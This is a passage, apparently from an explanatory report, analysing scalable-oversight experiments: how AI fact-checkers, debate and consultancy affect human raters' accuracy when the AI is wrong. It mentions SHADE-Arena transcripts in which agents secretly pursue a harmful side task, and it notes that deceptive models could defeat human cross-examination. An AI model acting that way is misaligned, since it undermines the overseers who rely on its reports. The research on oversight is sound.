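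Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using existing answer keys in place of experts. One task used specialised exam questions, and the other used questions about a 5,000-word story, which participants did not have time to read in the five minutes they had to answer. On each task, one of the five participants scored far higher without help than the others did (84% against 57% on the exam, and 89% against 49% on the story) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded these two people because the design requires evaluators who know less than the model. With help, the remaining participants scored about ten points higher than the model did alone, but this result does not apply to evaluators who are better than their assistant.

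Sandwiching works only while someone can still judge the task better than the model. Bowman and colleagues hope to develop methods reliable enough to use when no such expert exists. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and note that for some subjects, such as moral reasoning, there may already be no good way to get them.

### When the reference answer is wrong

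On a yes-or-no question, a wrong reference answer reverses both the assistant's score and the evaluator's. If the assistant was correct, the case is counted as assistant-wrong, so an evaluator who agreed appears to have been misled, and one who wrongly rejected the advice gets credit for catching an error.

Even a few wrong labels can distort the results. Suppose 2% of the labels in the example of 1,000 outputs are wrong at random. Of the 951 cases where the critic is right, 19 move into the assistant-wrong group, while one of its 49 real errors moves out. The group now has 67 cases, and the critic was right in 28% of them. If the critic's help raised accuracy by 15 points when it was right and did no harm when it was wrong, the study would still report a loss of about four points in this group. The problem grows as assistants improve. If the critic were wrong on only 1% of cases, the same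 rate of label errors would mean that mislabeled cases made up two-thirds of the group.

McAleese and colleagues found signs of bad labels in OpenAI's data. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. If the original labels were the reference, every critique in that 24% would count as a false alarm. But some reviewers may have believed flaws that CriticGPT invented, so 24% is not a reliable estimate of how many labels were wrong.

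The label used to score an assistant sometimes differs slightly from the question people were asked. Xu and colleagues asked people whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious, using transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents carry out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. They labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed both tasks and non-deceptive if it completed only the ordinary one. An agent that tried the harmful task and failed could therefore count as non-deceptive, and an assistant that correctly flagged the attempt would be marked wrong.

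A test built on a list of known flaws also can't show whether any new issue a reviewer raises is real. Trębacz and colleagues note this limit in their own test, which used issues that people had already identified. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that check scientific code against a written description. If the description does not settle what a value should be, the share of errors found "measures the benchmark as much as the auditor".

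Researchers can reduce these distortions by having new experts re-examine every case where the assistant and the reference disagree, without telling them which verdict was the assistant's. In the example, that means 67 cases rather than 1,000. The experts should also re-examine a random sample of the cases where the two verdicts agree, especially those where both were "sound", because an undetected flaw would otherwise count as a correct pass.

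## Which kinds of help mislead human raters when an AI fact-checker is wrong?

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help from a single assistant and had an unassisted group judge the same sentences as the assisted groups. The results therefore show which parts of an AI's output help people and which mislead them.

The team expected wrong verdicts to cause problems more than a year before its results came out. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described a hypothetical experiment in which AI help raises overall accuracy, but raters do worse than they would alone when the AI is wrong. She called this over-trust, and counted any accuracy below 100% when the AI is right as a sign of under-trust. She had no results to share yet, but said the team was testing whether to show raters verdicts, search results, quotations or opposing arguments.

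### The task and the fact-checker

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In the team's example task, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater checks a sentence saying that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae.

The raters were paid workers from the online platform Prolific, and they could search the web themselves. They chose from labels such as "accurate", "disputed" and "unsupported". The team treated every label except "accurate" as a judgement that the sentence was inaccurate, and counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

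To build the fact-checker, the team trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It picks out the most relevant quotations, word for word, with links to their sources.
4. It explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations, and gives a verdict on each.
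5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

The team ran this process 50 times for each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33. The fact-checker's verdict was the majority verdict of those runs, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. Because the verdict was either "accurate" or "inaccurate", confidence could range from 50% to 100%. Most assisted raters saw material from one run that agreed with the majority. A second model, trained on people's preferences between fact-checks, chose that run.

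The fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, while unassisted raters averaged 75.1% in the first wave of the study. An organisation choosing between the two would pick the AI, so the team looked for sentences where people could still improve on it.

### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

The fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was correct 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several unassisted raters was correct 71.3% of the time.

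The team therefore used confidence-based routing, taking people's majority vote on these 280 sentences and keeping the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement, even though people judged only 15% of the sentences.

Routing also limits how much raters can help. More than half of the AI's errors, about 125 of 236, were on sentences above the cut-off. No rater sees those sentences, so even perfect raters could only raise the system's accuracy to 93.5%.

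The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences it used to measure the system's accuracy, which may make routing look slightly better than it is. Similar cut-offs worked best in a later wave, but that wave reused the same sentences, so it does not show that the cut-off would suit new ones. Routing also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone on a wider range of tasks, because their model's confidence was similar on right and wrong answers.

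### Ten groups of raters

In the second wave, the team divided raters into ten groups, each with about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different material from the fact-checker:

- **Search results** included the fact-checker's queries, links to web pages and short extracts.
- **Evidence** added the quotations that the fact-checker had selected as most relevant.
- Six groups saw different combinations of the fact-checker's **reasoning, verdicts and confidence**. Raters who saw the reasoning also saw the evidence.
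- **Opposing cases** gave raters two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

Raters judged sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, in case better help made it worthwhile to send more sentences to people. The results below cover only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. They are averages for individual raters, because the groups were too small for majority votes to be useful.

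| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% | About 46% |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | About 53% |
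| Overall verdict alone | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two groups) | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the study's results. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored 69.8% overall and 86% where the AI was right, which implies about 45% where it was wrong. The other two figures come from the study's statistical model, which estimates how much each kind of help reduced the odds of a correct judgement. Using the model to calculate the first figure gives 43% instead of 45%.

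The paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The appendix figure is probably correct, because unassisted raters scored 71.3% on the roughly 169 sentences the AI got right and 61.5% on the rest of the 280, for a weighted average of 67.4%. Evidence raised accuracy by six points if the baseline is 67.3%, but by only four if it is 69.3%.

This study reports 71.3% for two different measures. In the first wave, it was the accuracy of majority votes by unassisted raters on all 280 sentences. In the second wave, it was the average accuracy of individual unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI got right.

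### What a wrong verdict did to raters

Of the kinds of help, the fact-checker's complete reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when it was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. On sentences it got wrong, raters who saw this material were correct less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Seeing it reduced their odds of a correct judgement on those sentences by an estimated 54%, or 47% if they also saw the AI's confidence (p < 0.001 for both).

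These raters could also check the quoted evidence on screen, but the AI's conclusions still misled them. When the AI was right, they were about seven points more accurate than raters who saw only the search results and evidence, but when it was wrong, they were 19 points less accurate.

Warnings did not prevent it either. The instructions told raters that the fact-checker was still learning and could make mistakes. Its help appeared in a box labelled experimental, with a warning that it could be misleading and a note beside each verdict that it could be incorrect. Every assisted group saw warnings, so we can't tell from this study whether raters would have done worse without them.

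Some raters also saw the AI's confidence, which was never above 62% on these sentences. The display described even 65% as "low", so a rater who took the confidence seriously would have treated the verdict as only a little better than a guess. However, among raters who saw the full reasoning and verdicts, accuracy on the AI's errors was almost the same whether or not they also saw its confidence.

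Jain and colleagues conclude that raters tend to over-rely on an AI's verdict when it comes with the AI's confidence or reasoning. The evidence about confidence is weak. The verdict with confidence caused a statistically significant loss (p = 0.042), while the verdict alone did not. But at least one of the groups without a significant loss had an estimated effect almost as large, so the result may depend on which groups happened to cross the usual significance threshold. The much larger losses with reasoning and verdicts are harder to explain by chance.

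### Evidence alone and opposing cases

Evidence was the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. Accuracy rose by eight points on the AI's correct verdicts (p = 0.009) and by 2.5 points on its wrong ones, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. Judging by the standard errors for the other groups, the data on wrong verdicts are consistent with anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about ten.

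Evidence was also the only help that significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences (p = 0.023), but that result is not very secure. The team compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline, and if none had any effect, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. The analysis also allowed for differences between raters but not between sentences, which probably understates the uncertainty. Evidence did significantly better than opposing cases and than the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than search results alone or the full output of reasoning and verdicts. The case for evidence over the full output therefore depends mainly on the results for sentences the AI got wrong.

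Jain and colleagues caution that a wrong verdict can rest on useful evidence. Evidence could therefore have helped raters where the AI had misread good quotations and hurt them where the quotations were misleading, leaving almost no change on average across the 111 sentences.

The raters who saw opposing cases always had one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so sorting their results by the AI's majority verdict does little to show whether their help was wrong. The format resembles a debate in which each side gets only one turn. It had no detectable effect, though overall accuracy was slightly below the unassisted baseline.

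This was not a strong test of debate, because the team had not trained the fact-checker to argue for both answers. Raters also had to read twice as much text as with the next longest form of help, and some may have ignored it. The team also notes that in earlier experiments debate helped mainly when the AI systems had information the judge lacked, whereas these raters could search the web themselves. Raters who saw only search results did no better than the unassisted group either, perhaps because they could have found similar pages on their own.

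The researchers measure over-reliance against the unassisted group, but they count every mistake on a sentence the AI got right as under-reliance. That includes mistakes by raters who saw only search results and not the AI's verdict. Those mistakes could equally have happened because the sentences were hard.

### Applying the two thresholds

The earlier formulas for the break-even error rate and the deference threshold can be applied to the second-wave results.

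| What raters saw | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Better than no help | Better than the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and evidence | 8.0 points | None (2.5-point rise) | At any error rate | Above 24% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 14.7 points | About 16 points | Below about 47% | Above about 24% |
| No help | – | – | – | Above 32% |

Evidence alone has no break-even rate, because raters' accuracy rose both on sentences the AI judged correctly and on those it got wrong. Even if the true effect on the sentences it got wrong were a six-point loss, the break-even rate would be 57%, which is above the error rate of any usable fact-checker.

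The full reasoning and verdicts also pass the test, because the AI was wrong on about 40% of the routed sentences, below the break-even rate of 47%. Raters were about two percentage points more accurate overall than without help, although the difference was not significant. But they would do better without this help if a mistake on a sentence the AI gets wrong does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a mistake on one it gets right.

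Comparing the full output only with no help also leaves out the better alternative, which is to show raters the evidence alone. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence raises raters' accuracy by about seven points where the AI is right and lowers it by 19 where it is wrong, so the addition improves overall accuracy only if the AI's error rate is below about 26%. Below about 24%, the AI alone is more accurate than raters with either kind of help. On these figures, showing raters the full output is the most accurate choice only when the error rate is between about 24% and 26%.

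At the AI's 40% error rate on the routed sentences, people were more accurate than the AI even without help. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was wrong 12.3% of the time, well below every threshold in the last column. This agrees with the team's finding that when people judged every sentence, AI help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone.

Despite that agreement, the 24% figure may not hold for the whole set, because the gain and loss were measured only on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. If we reweight the unassisted accuracies of 71.3% and 61.5% to an AI error rate of 12.3%, we would expect unassisted raters to be correct on 70.1% of all sentences, but they were correct on 75.1% in the first wave. The sentences on which the AI was confident seem to have been easier for people too.

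Raters might also respond differently to a confident error. A wrong verdict labelled 95% confident could be more persuasive than one labelled 60%, and the evidence behind it might be more one-sided. Shi and colleagues call evidence-focused help a promising starting point. They recommend testing it on answers that a model gets confidently wrong, because routing may keep those answers from reaching people.

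### Does paying for accuracy help?

Raters may follow a wrong verdict because checking it takes effort. To test this, the team offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right.

The bonus did not significantly change accuracy. Unassisted raters scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, while raters who saw evidence scored 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Raters who saw the full reasoning and verdicts did slightly worse with the bonus, though the difference could be chance. An 80% target may have been a poor incentive on sentences this hard, since many raters could expect to miss it.

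Among raters with a bonus, the 3.5-point advantage from evidence was not statistically significant. Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant may not be useful for higher-quality raters. The bonus results only weakly support this idea, because 3.5 points is not clearly different from the six-point advantage among raters without a bonus.

### Combining routing with evidence

The study's most accurate result came from combining routing with evidence. Because the second-wave groups were too small for useful majority votes, the team ran another experiment in which 264 people saw search results and evidence while judging sentences. On the 280 routed sentences, individuals averaged 75.1% accuracy and majority votes reached 84.5%. With those votes, the whole system was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% with unassisted votes from the first wave.

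Practice may explain part of that two-point improvement, because anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join this one. In a third wave, practised raters with no help brought the system to 90.3%, about halfway between the two results. Each sentence received fewer votes in that wave, which probably lowered the result. In the second wave, majority voting raised accuracy on the routed sentences by nine points, compared with six points from evidence.

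At 91.3% accuracy, the system made about 168 errors. Roughly 43 were on sentences that people judged, and the other 125 were on sentences routed to the AI. Better help for raters could therefore remove at most about a quarter of these errors. To remove the rest, the organisation would have to send people more sentences or different ones.

### When the raters had more practice

The third wave tested whether the help still worked once raters had more experience. It was much larger than the second, averaging about 470 people in each of four groups. One group had no help, one saw search results and evidence, and two saw the full reasoning and verdicts, one with the AI's confidence and one without.

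On the 280 sentences, unassisted individuals were correct 74.1% of the time in the third wave, up from 67.3% in the second. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. With majority votes, the routed system was 90.5% accurate when raters saw evidence and 90.3% when they had no help. The third wave was large enough that having too few raters is unlikely to explain this. Practised raters may have become better at finding evidence themselves, or the benefit in the smaller second wave may have been partly luck.

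Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the routed sentences to 70.0%, about four points lower than without help (p = 0.004). Showing the same reasoning and verdicts without the confidence score caused no significant loss of accuracy at the 62% cut-off.

The change fits the earlier finding that skilled evaluators can tolerate fewer errors from an assistant. In the second wave, the full output with confidence had a break-even rate of about 45%, above the AI's 40% error rate on these sentences. By the third wave, the raters had improved enough that the same output lowered their accuracy on the same sentences. If it still helped where the AI was right and hurt where it was wrong, the break-even rate must have fallen below the AI's unchanged 40% error rate.

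Jain and colleagues therefore call the combination of people and AI a "moving target" and recommend adjusting both the help and the routing as raters improve. Routing was still worthwhile in the third wave. Even the raters who did worse because they had seen the full output were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences. Using their majority votes raised the system's accuracy to 88.9%, from 87.7% for the AI alone.

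## Do people catch a model's errors after it has given them its answer?

The raters in the Google DeepMind study had a separate fact-checking AI to advise them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In that case, the person's only adviser is the model itself.

### People who beat the model

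In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable model about four-option questions scored higher than the model did.

| | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

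To score higher than the model, participants must have been right on some questions it got wrong. Even if they had accepted every right answer from the model at its best, they would have needed to be right on at least 28% of the exam questions it got wrong.

Participants said they checked the model's answers in several ways. On the exam, they asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between so that the model could not repeat itself. On the story, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text. They still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

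Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. This probably didn't inflate the results much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the work to the second.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

People can outscore a model without catching any of its errors, by answering the questions they already know and copying the model on the others. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs that participants had done this on the exam. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who reset the conversation at least once, which is a way to cross-examine the model, were also right less often.

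A rough calculation shows how well this simple strategy could work. If participants knew some of the exam answers and guessed the rest at random, their unaided score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43%. If they gave those answers and copied the model on the rest, and the model was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly their actual score. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know and that the remaining questions are no harder than average for the model. Still, participants could have scored this well without any skill at judging the model's claims.

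The message counts are weaker evidence than they may appear, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if every conversation helped. The pattern also did not appear in the story questions, where participants could check what the model said against the text.

In the version of *Confirmation Bias* published in 2026, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues say only that the strategy of answering from one's own knowledge "likely contributed" to the earlier results. Their main concern is that it will stop working as models improve, because it adds nothing once a model knows everything its overseer knows.

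### When people have little knowledge to fall back on

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with questions that few people could answer unaided. They gave 192 online workers four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers had already asked the model these questions directly, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, though most of the details suggest GPT-3.5.

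Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They gave their own answer first, with a probability, then questioned the model and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up elsewhere.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's original answer every time would have scored 75%. The four-point shortfall was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

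Participants typically became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues measured changes in belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds a person gives to an answer. Belief in the model's answer rose by 1.51 when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who began undecided, that would mean going from 50% to 82% confidence in a right answer, or from 50% to 69% in a wrong one.

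The two conditional accuracies follow from the published counts. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. The deference threshold is therefore about 32%, meaning that people who questioned this model would be more accurate than people who simply accepted its answers only if it were wrong on more than about 32% of questions. It was wrong on 25%, so participants would have been more accurate overall if they had accepted every answer.

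Participants clearly did better after conversations with the model than when working alone. If their first guesses were equally accurate on the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong, they gained about 27 points on the former and lost about 18 on the latter. At those rates, the conversations would improve accuracy overall unless the model was wrong on more than about 61% of questions, and it was wrong on 25%.

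The 37.5% also overstates how often people caught an error. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model supported the right answer, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. Another 12 participants succeeded for reasons unrelated to skilful questioning. For example, four seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six had learned nothing useful. The remaining 40 people, about one in five of the 192, drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from what the model told them, or did both.

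Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently mistaken or deliberately deceptive.

### Arguments for both answers

The half of participants who had also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before they began chatting were significantly more accurate than the other half on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

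Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so if the whole difference came from those questions, accuracy on them would differ by 16 points.

The arguments may have helped by making people trust the model less in general. People who had read both arguments moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 log-odds, compared with 1.60 for those who had not. The researchers had expected the arguments to make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they found no significant effect. A general drop in trust should also make people reject more right answers. The researchers did not detect such a loss of accuracy, although people who had read the arguments gave probabilities further from the truth on average.

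### Twenty minutes of research on every question

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to outside sources, which might help them catch errors. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

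Freelancers who saw only the answer were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also had the list. They spent about 16 hours per person on research but did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and scored 73% on average. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four points among freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer. If each of those freelancers had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points. Their actual spread was smaller, which suggests that they tended to give the same answers, as they would if most of them followed GPT-4.

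Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The AI may have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the weakest researchers' scores to its own level, leaving the average unchanged. But ten people are too few to establish this, and they were not assigned to the group at random.

Doing their own research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even in the second wave of the experiment, which offered $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but 20 minutes of research should have lowered people's confidence in the wrong answers.

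Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that when people found support for any part of GPT-4's reasoning, they took it as support for the conclusion. That is plausible, but the web pages may have been misleading. If a question is hard enough that GPT-4 gets it wrong, an amateur with a search engine might also become more confident in the wrong answer, even without seeing GPT-4's answer first. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a larger, randomly chosen group to research the same questions without GPT-4's answers.

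The list of points to research did not help, and in the first wave people who had it did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). Experts thought that only about 40% of the points would be useful for a non-expert to research. People with the list moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as everyone else did but less towards its right ones, so the list seems to have made them more doubtful only when GPT-4 was right.

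Hiding the model's answer might not remove the problem, because evaluators can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. An evaluator who knows the model is usually right, and whose employer would like the claim to be true, may lean towards believing it before the evaluation begins.

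### Models assigned to argue for the wrong answer

In many earlier oversight experiments, the researchers decided when the adviser would be wrong. In *consultancy*, a method that Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The researchers compare this with a debate between two advisers. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the advisers, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) also replaced the human judges with weaker models.

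The effect of wrong advice is much easier to measure when researchers assign the assistant's answers, because half of them are then wrong. In the earlier example, having wrong advice on 50 questions instead of ten would shrink the margin of error from about 19 points to about eight.

Assigned errors, like other planted errors, may differ from those the model would make itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can be artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse. If the model argues badly for such an answer, judges will catch the error more easily than a natural one, and the experiment will understate the harm. The experiment could also overstate the harm by attaching wrong advice to easy questions.

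An error rate of 50% also favours debate in the overall comparison. Suppose that judges are right 80% of the time when a single adviser is right, 40% when it is wrong, and 70% after a debate. If the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, judges are right 60% of the time overall, ten points less than after a debate. But if the adviser chose its own answers and was wrong on only 10% of questions, judges would be right 76% of the time, six points more than after a debate. The two methods would tie if the adviser was wrong 25% of the time.

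The same arithmetic affects one of Khan and colleagues' best-known findings. According to Recchia and colleagues, the judges in Khan's study agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Judges who always agree with an adviser that is right half the time will score 50%, however persuasive the adviser is. Outside the experiment, a stronger model would usually also be right more often, so agreeing with it more could raise accuracy.

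Kenton and colleagues added a version of consultancy, called *open consultancy*, in which the adviser picks its own answer. Overall, their AI judges did no better with the equivalent form of debate than with open consultancy. They did better with debate when the model's chosen answer was wrong and worse when it was right. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

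Newer studies address some of these weaknesses. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who already held strong views. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. But the single adviser used for comparison still argued for the right answer only half the time, so the study doesn't show whether debate would beat an adviser that was usually right.

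*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) controls what judges believe at the start, so that about half begin with a correct general belief and half with a mistaken one. The researchers can therefore tell whether a judge improved through the debate or already knew the answer, which addresses the objection to the 2022 experiment. The finding that weaker models did not correct their judgments is also a reason for caution about earlier experiments that used weak models in place of human judges.

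Another approach is to use errors the models make on their own rather than errors they were told to make. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two expert models answer each question independently and keeps only the questions on which they disagree, so at least one answer to each must be wrong. However, this removes every question on which both models make the same mistake, and a judge has the least reason to suspect an error when the models agree.

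*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also uses assigned answers, but it runs each question twice, once with arguments for each side, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison. The judge was a small AI model and the questions were school mathematics, so learning how wrong advice affects people would require a version with human judges.

### Two suggestions from a model that was unsure

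Xu and colleagues studied mistakes that GPT-5-mini made on its own. On questions where the model's confidence was low, seeing its two suggested answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when its main answer was right (95% interval 5.8 to 29.0) and by 5.3 points when that answer was wrong (−2.2 to 12.7).

The team calls this over-reliance, but people still benefited when the model was wrong, only less than when it was right. Even that difference is uncertain, because it is about 12 points and, by a rough calculation, has a margin of error of about 14.

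Xu and colleagues report that when the model was wrong, people who adopted one of its two suggestions were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for people who rejected both. The gap doesn't show that the suggestions did harm, because people who rejected them may have known more about the question, and both groups did better than the 19.3% that people scored without the suggestions.

The best evidence of harm comes from individual questions. On 15 of the 191 questions in the wider low-confidence set, most people working without the suggestions were right, but most people who saw two wrong suggestions were not. Some of these questions were matters of taste, such as which caption was funniest, and others were tedious logic problems where a suggestion offered a shortcut. However, only a few people answered each question, so some majorities would have changed by chance. And because this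 count includes only questions that most people got right without the suggestions, any change could only be for the worse.

Even the people who received no suggestions could use AI, because the instructions allowed everyone to use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The experiment therefore measured what GPT-5-mini's suggestions added to any other help people found. The suggestions may add more for someone who has no other help.

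The team's other form of help divided each question into smaller tasks and asked people to do the ones the model was unsure about. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points where the model was right and rose by 1.2 where it was wrong, but neither change was significant. Xu and colleagues take the absence of a larger gain where the model was right as a sign that this method carries less risk of over-reliance. But that difference disappeared because people lost the benefit of the model's right answers, not because they caught more of its errors.

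### Reviewers who could check the file

A study of court work, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), had better results. In a *default judgment*, a court rules for the person bringing a case because the other side has not responded. Courts are supposed to check the paperwork first, but attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes for each debt case. The researchers built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites passages that reviewers can open in the original documents.

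The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right 88% of the time alone and 94% with the assistant, and they worked about a quarter faster with it. The assistant alone was right 93% of the time. Students with the assistant therefore did slightly better than they would have by accepting every recommendation, but the researchers did not show that this one-point advantage was statistically significant.

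People rarely catch an AI's errors after seeing its answer when the AI is better than they are. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with a superior AI typically did worse than the AI alone.

Worledge and colleagues report that students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but with only two possible verdicts, random guessing would correct half of them. Students who reviewed the same requirements without the assistant are a better baseline, and they got slightly more of these cases right. The assisted students therefore over-relied on the assistant somewhat, but they lost little by doing so and gained more from its correct recommendations.

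Citations may explain why these students did better than Recchia and colleagues' freelancers. A student could open the cited page and check whether the date of the last payment matched the recommendation, while a freelancer with no legal or medical training had to find and understand outside sources. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help works best when checking an answer is faster than finding one. But every student with the assistant saw both its recommendations and its citations, so the study can't show how much the citations contributed. In the fact-checking study, raters who saw quotations along with the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on its errors, perhaps because a quotation from the web is rarely as conclusive as a document in the case file.

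Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, where students rejected paperwork that was in order. The reviews included 89 unmet requirements, and the published rates imply that unaided students found 67 of them and assisted students found 75. Those eight extra defects account for only about a tenth of the additional correct decisions, but they matter more to a person being sued over a debt. Six of the eight involved the requirement that the sum requested match the original complaint.

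Several features of the study may have affected how many mistakes the students seemed to catch. The correct answers came from majority votes among law student research assistants, who did not always agree, so some of the assistant's apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. The website also marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied after ten minutes, which may have affected the slower, unaided students more. Court attorneys have more experience than the students but less than half as much time, and with four minutes for a whole case, they may not open the citations.

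## Does a break-even rate measured in an experiment hold in real oversight?

The court attorneys in Los Angeles might gain and lose different amounts from the review assistant than the law students who tested it, so the attorneys' break-even rate could differ.

The formula, g/(g + l), is algebra, so it holds for whatever cases and people a study measured. Applying the result elsewhere assumes that someone knows the assistant's error rate, that the gain and loss stay the same when the error rate, the cases or the evaluators change, and that average accuracy is a fair summary of what matters. All three assumptions are harder to meet in real oversight, though the first is less of a problem than one might expect.

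### An unknown error rate

Everyday oversight has no answer key, so nobody knows *p*. The usual remedy is an audit, in which experts work out the right answer for a random sample of outputs and count how often the assistant was wrong.

An audit can use a small sample because it only has to show whether the assistant's error rate is above or below the break-even rate. Suppose experts audit 50 outputs and find that the assistant misjudged three. The 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 1% to 17%. In the invented example with a gain of 15 points and a loss of 30, the break-even rate was 33%, with an interval from 21% to 53%. The two intervals are wide but don't overlap, so 50 cases are enough to conclude that the assistant's help raises overall accuracy.

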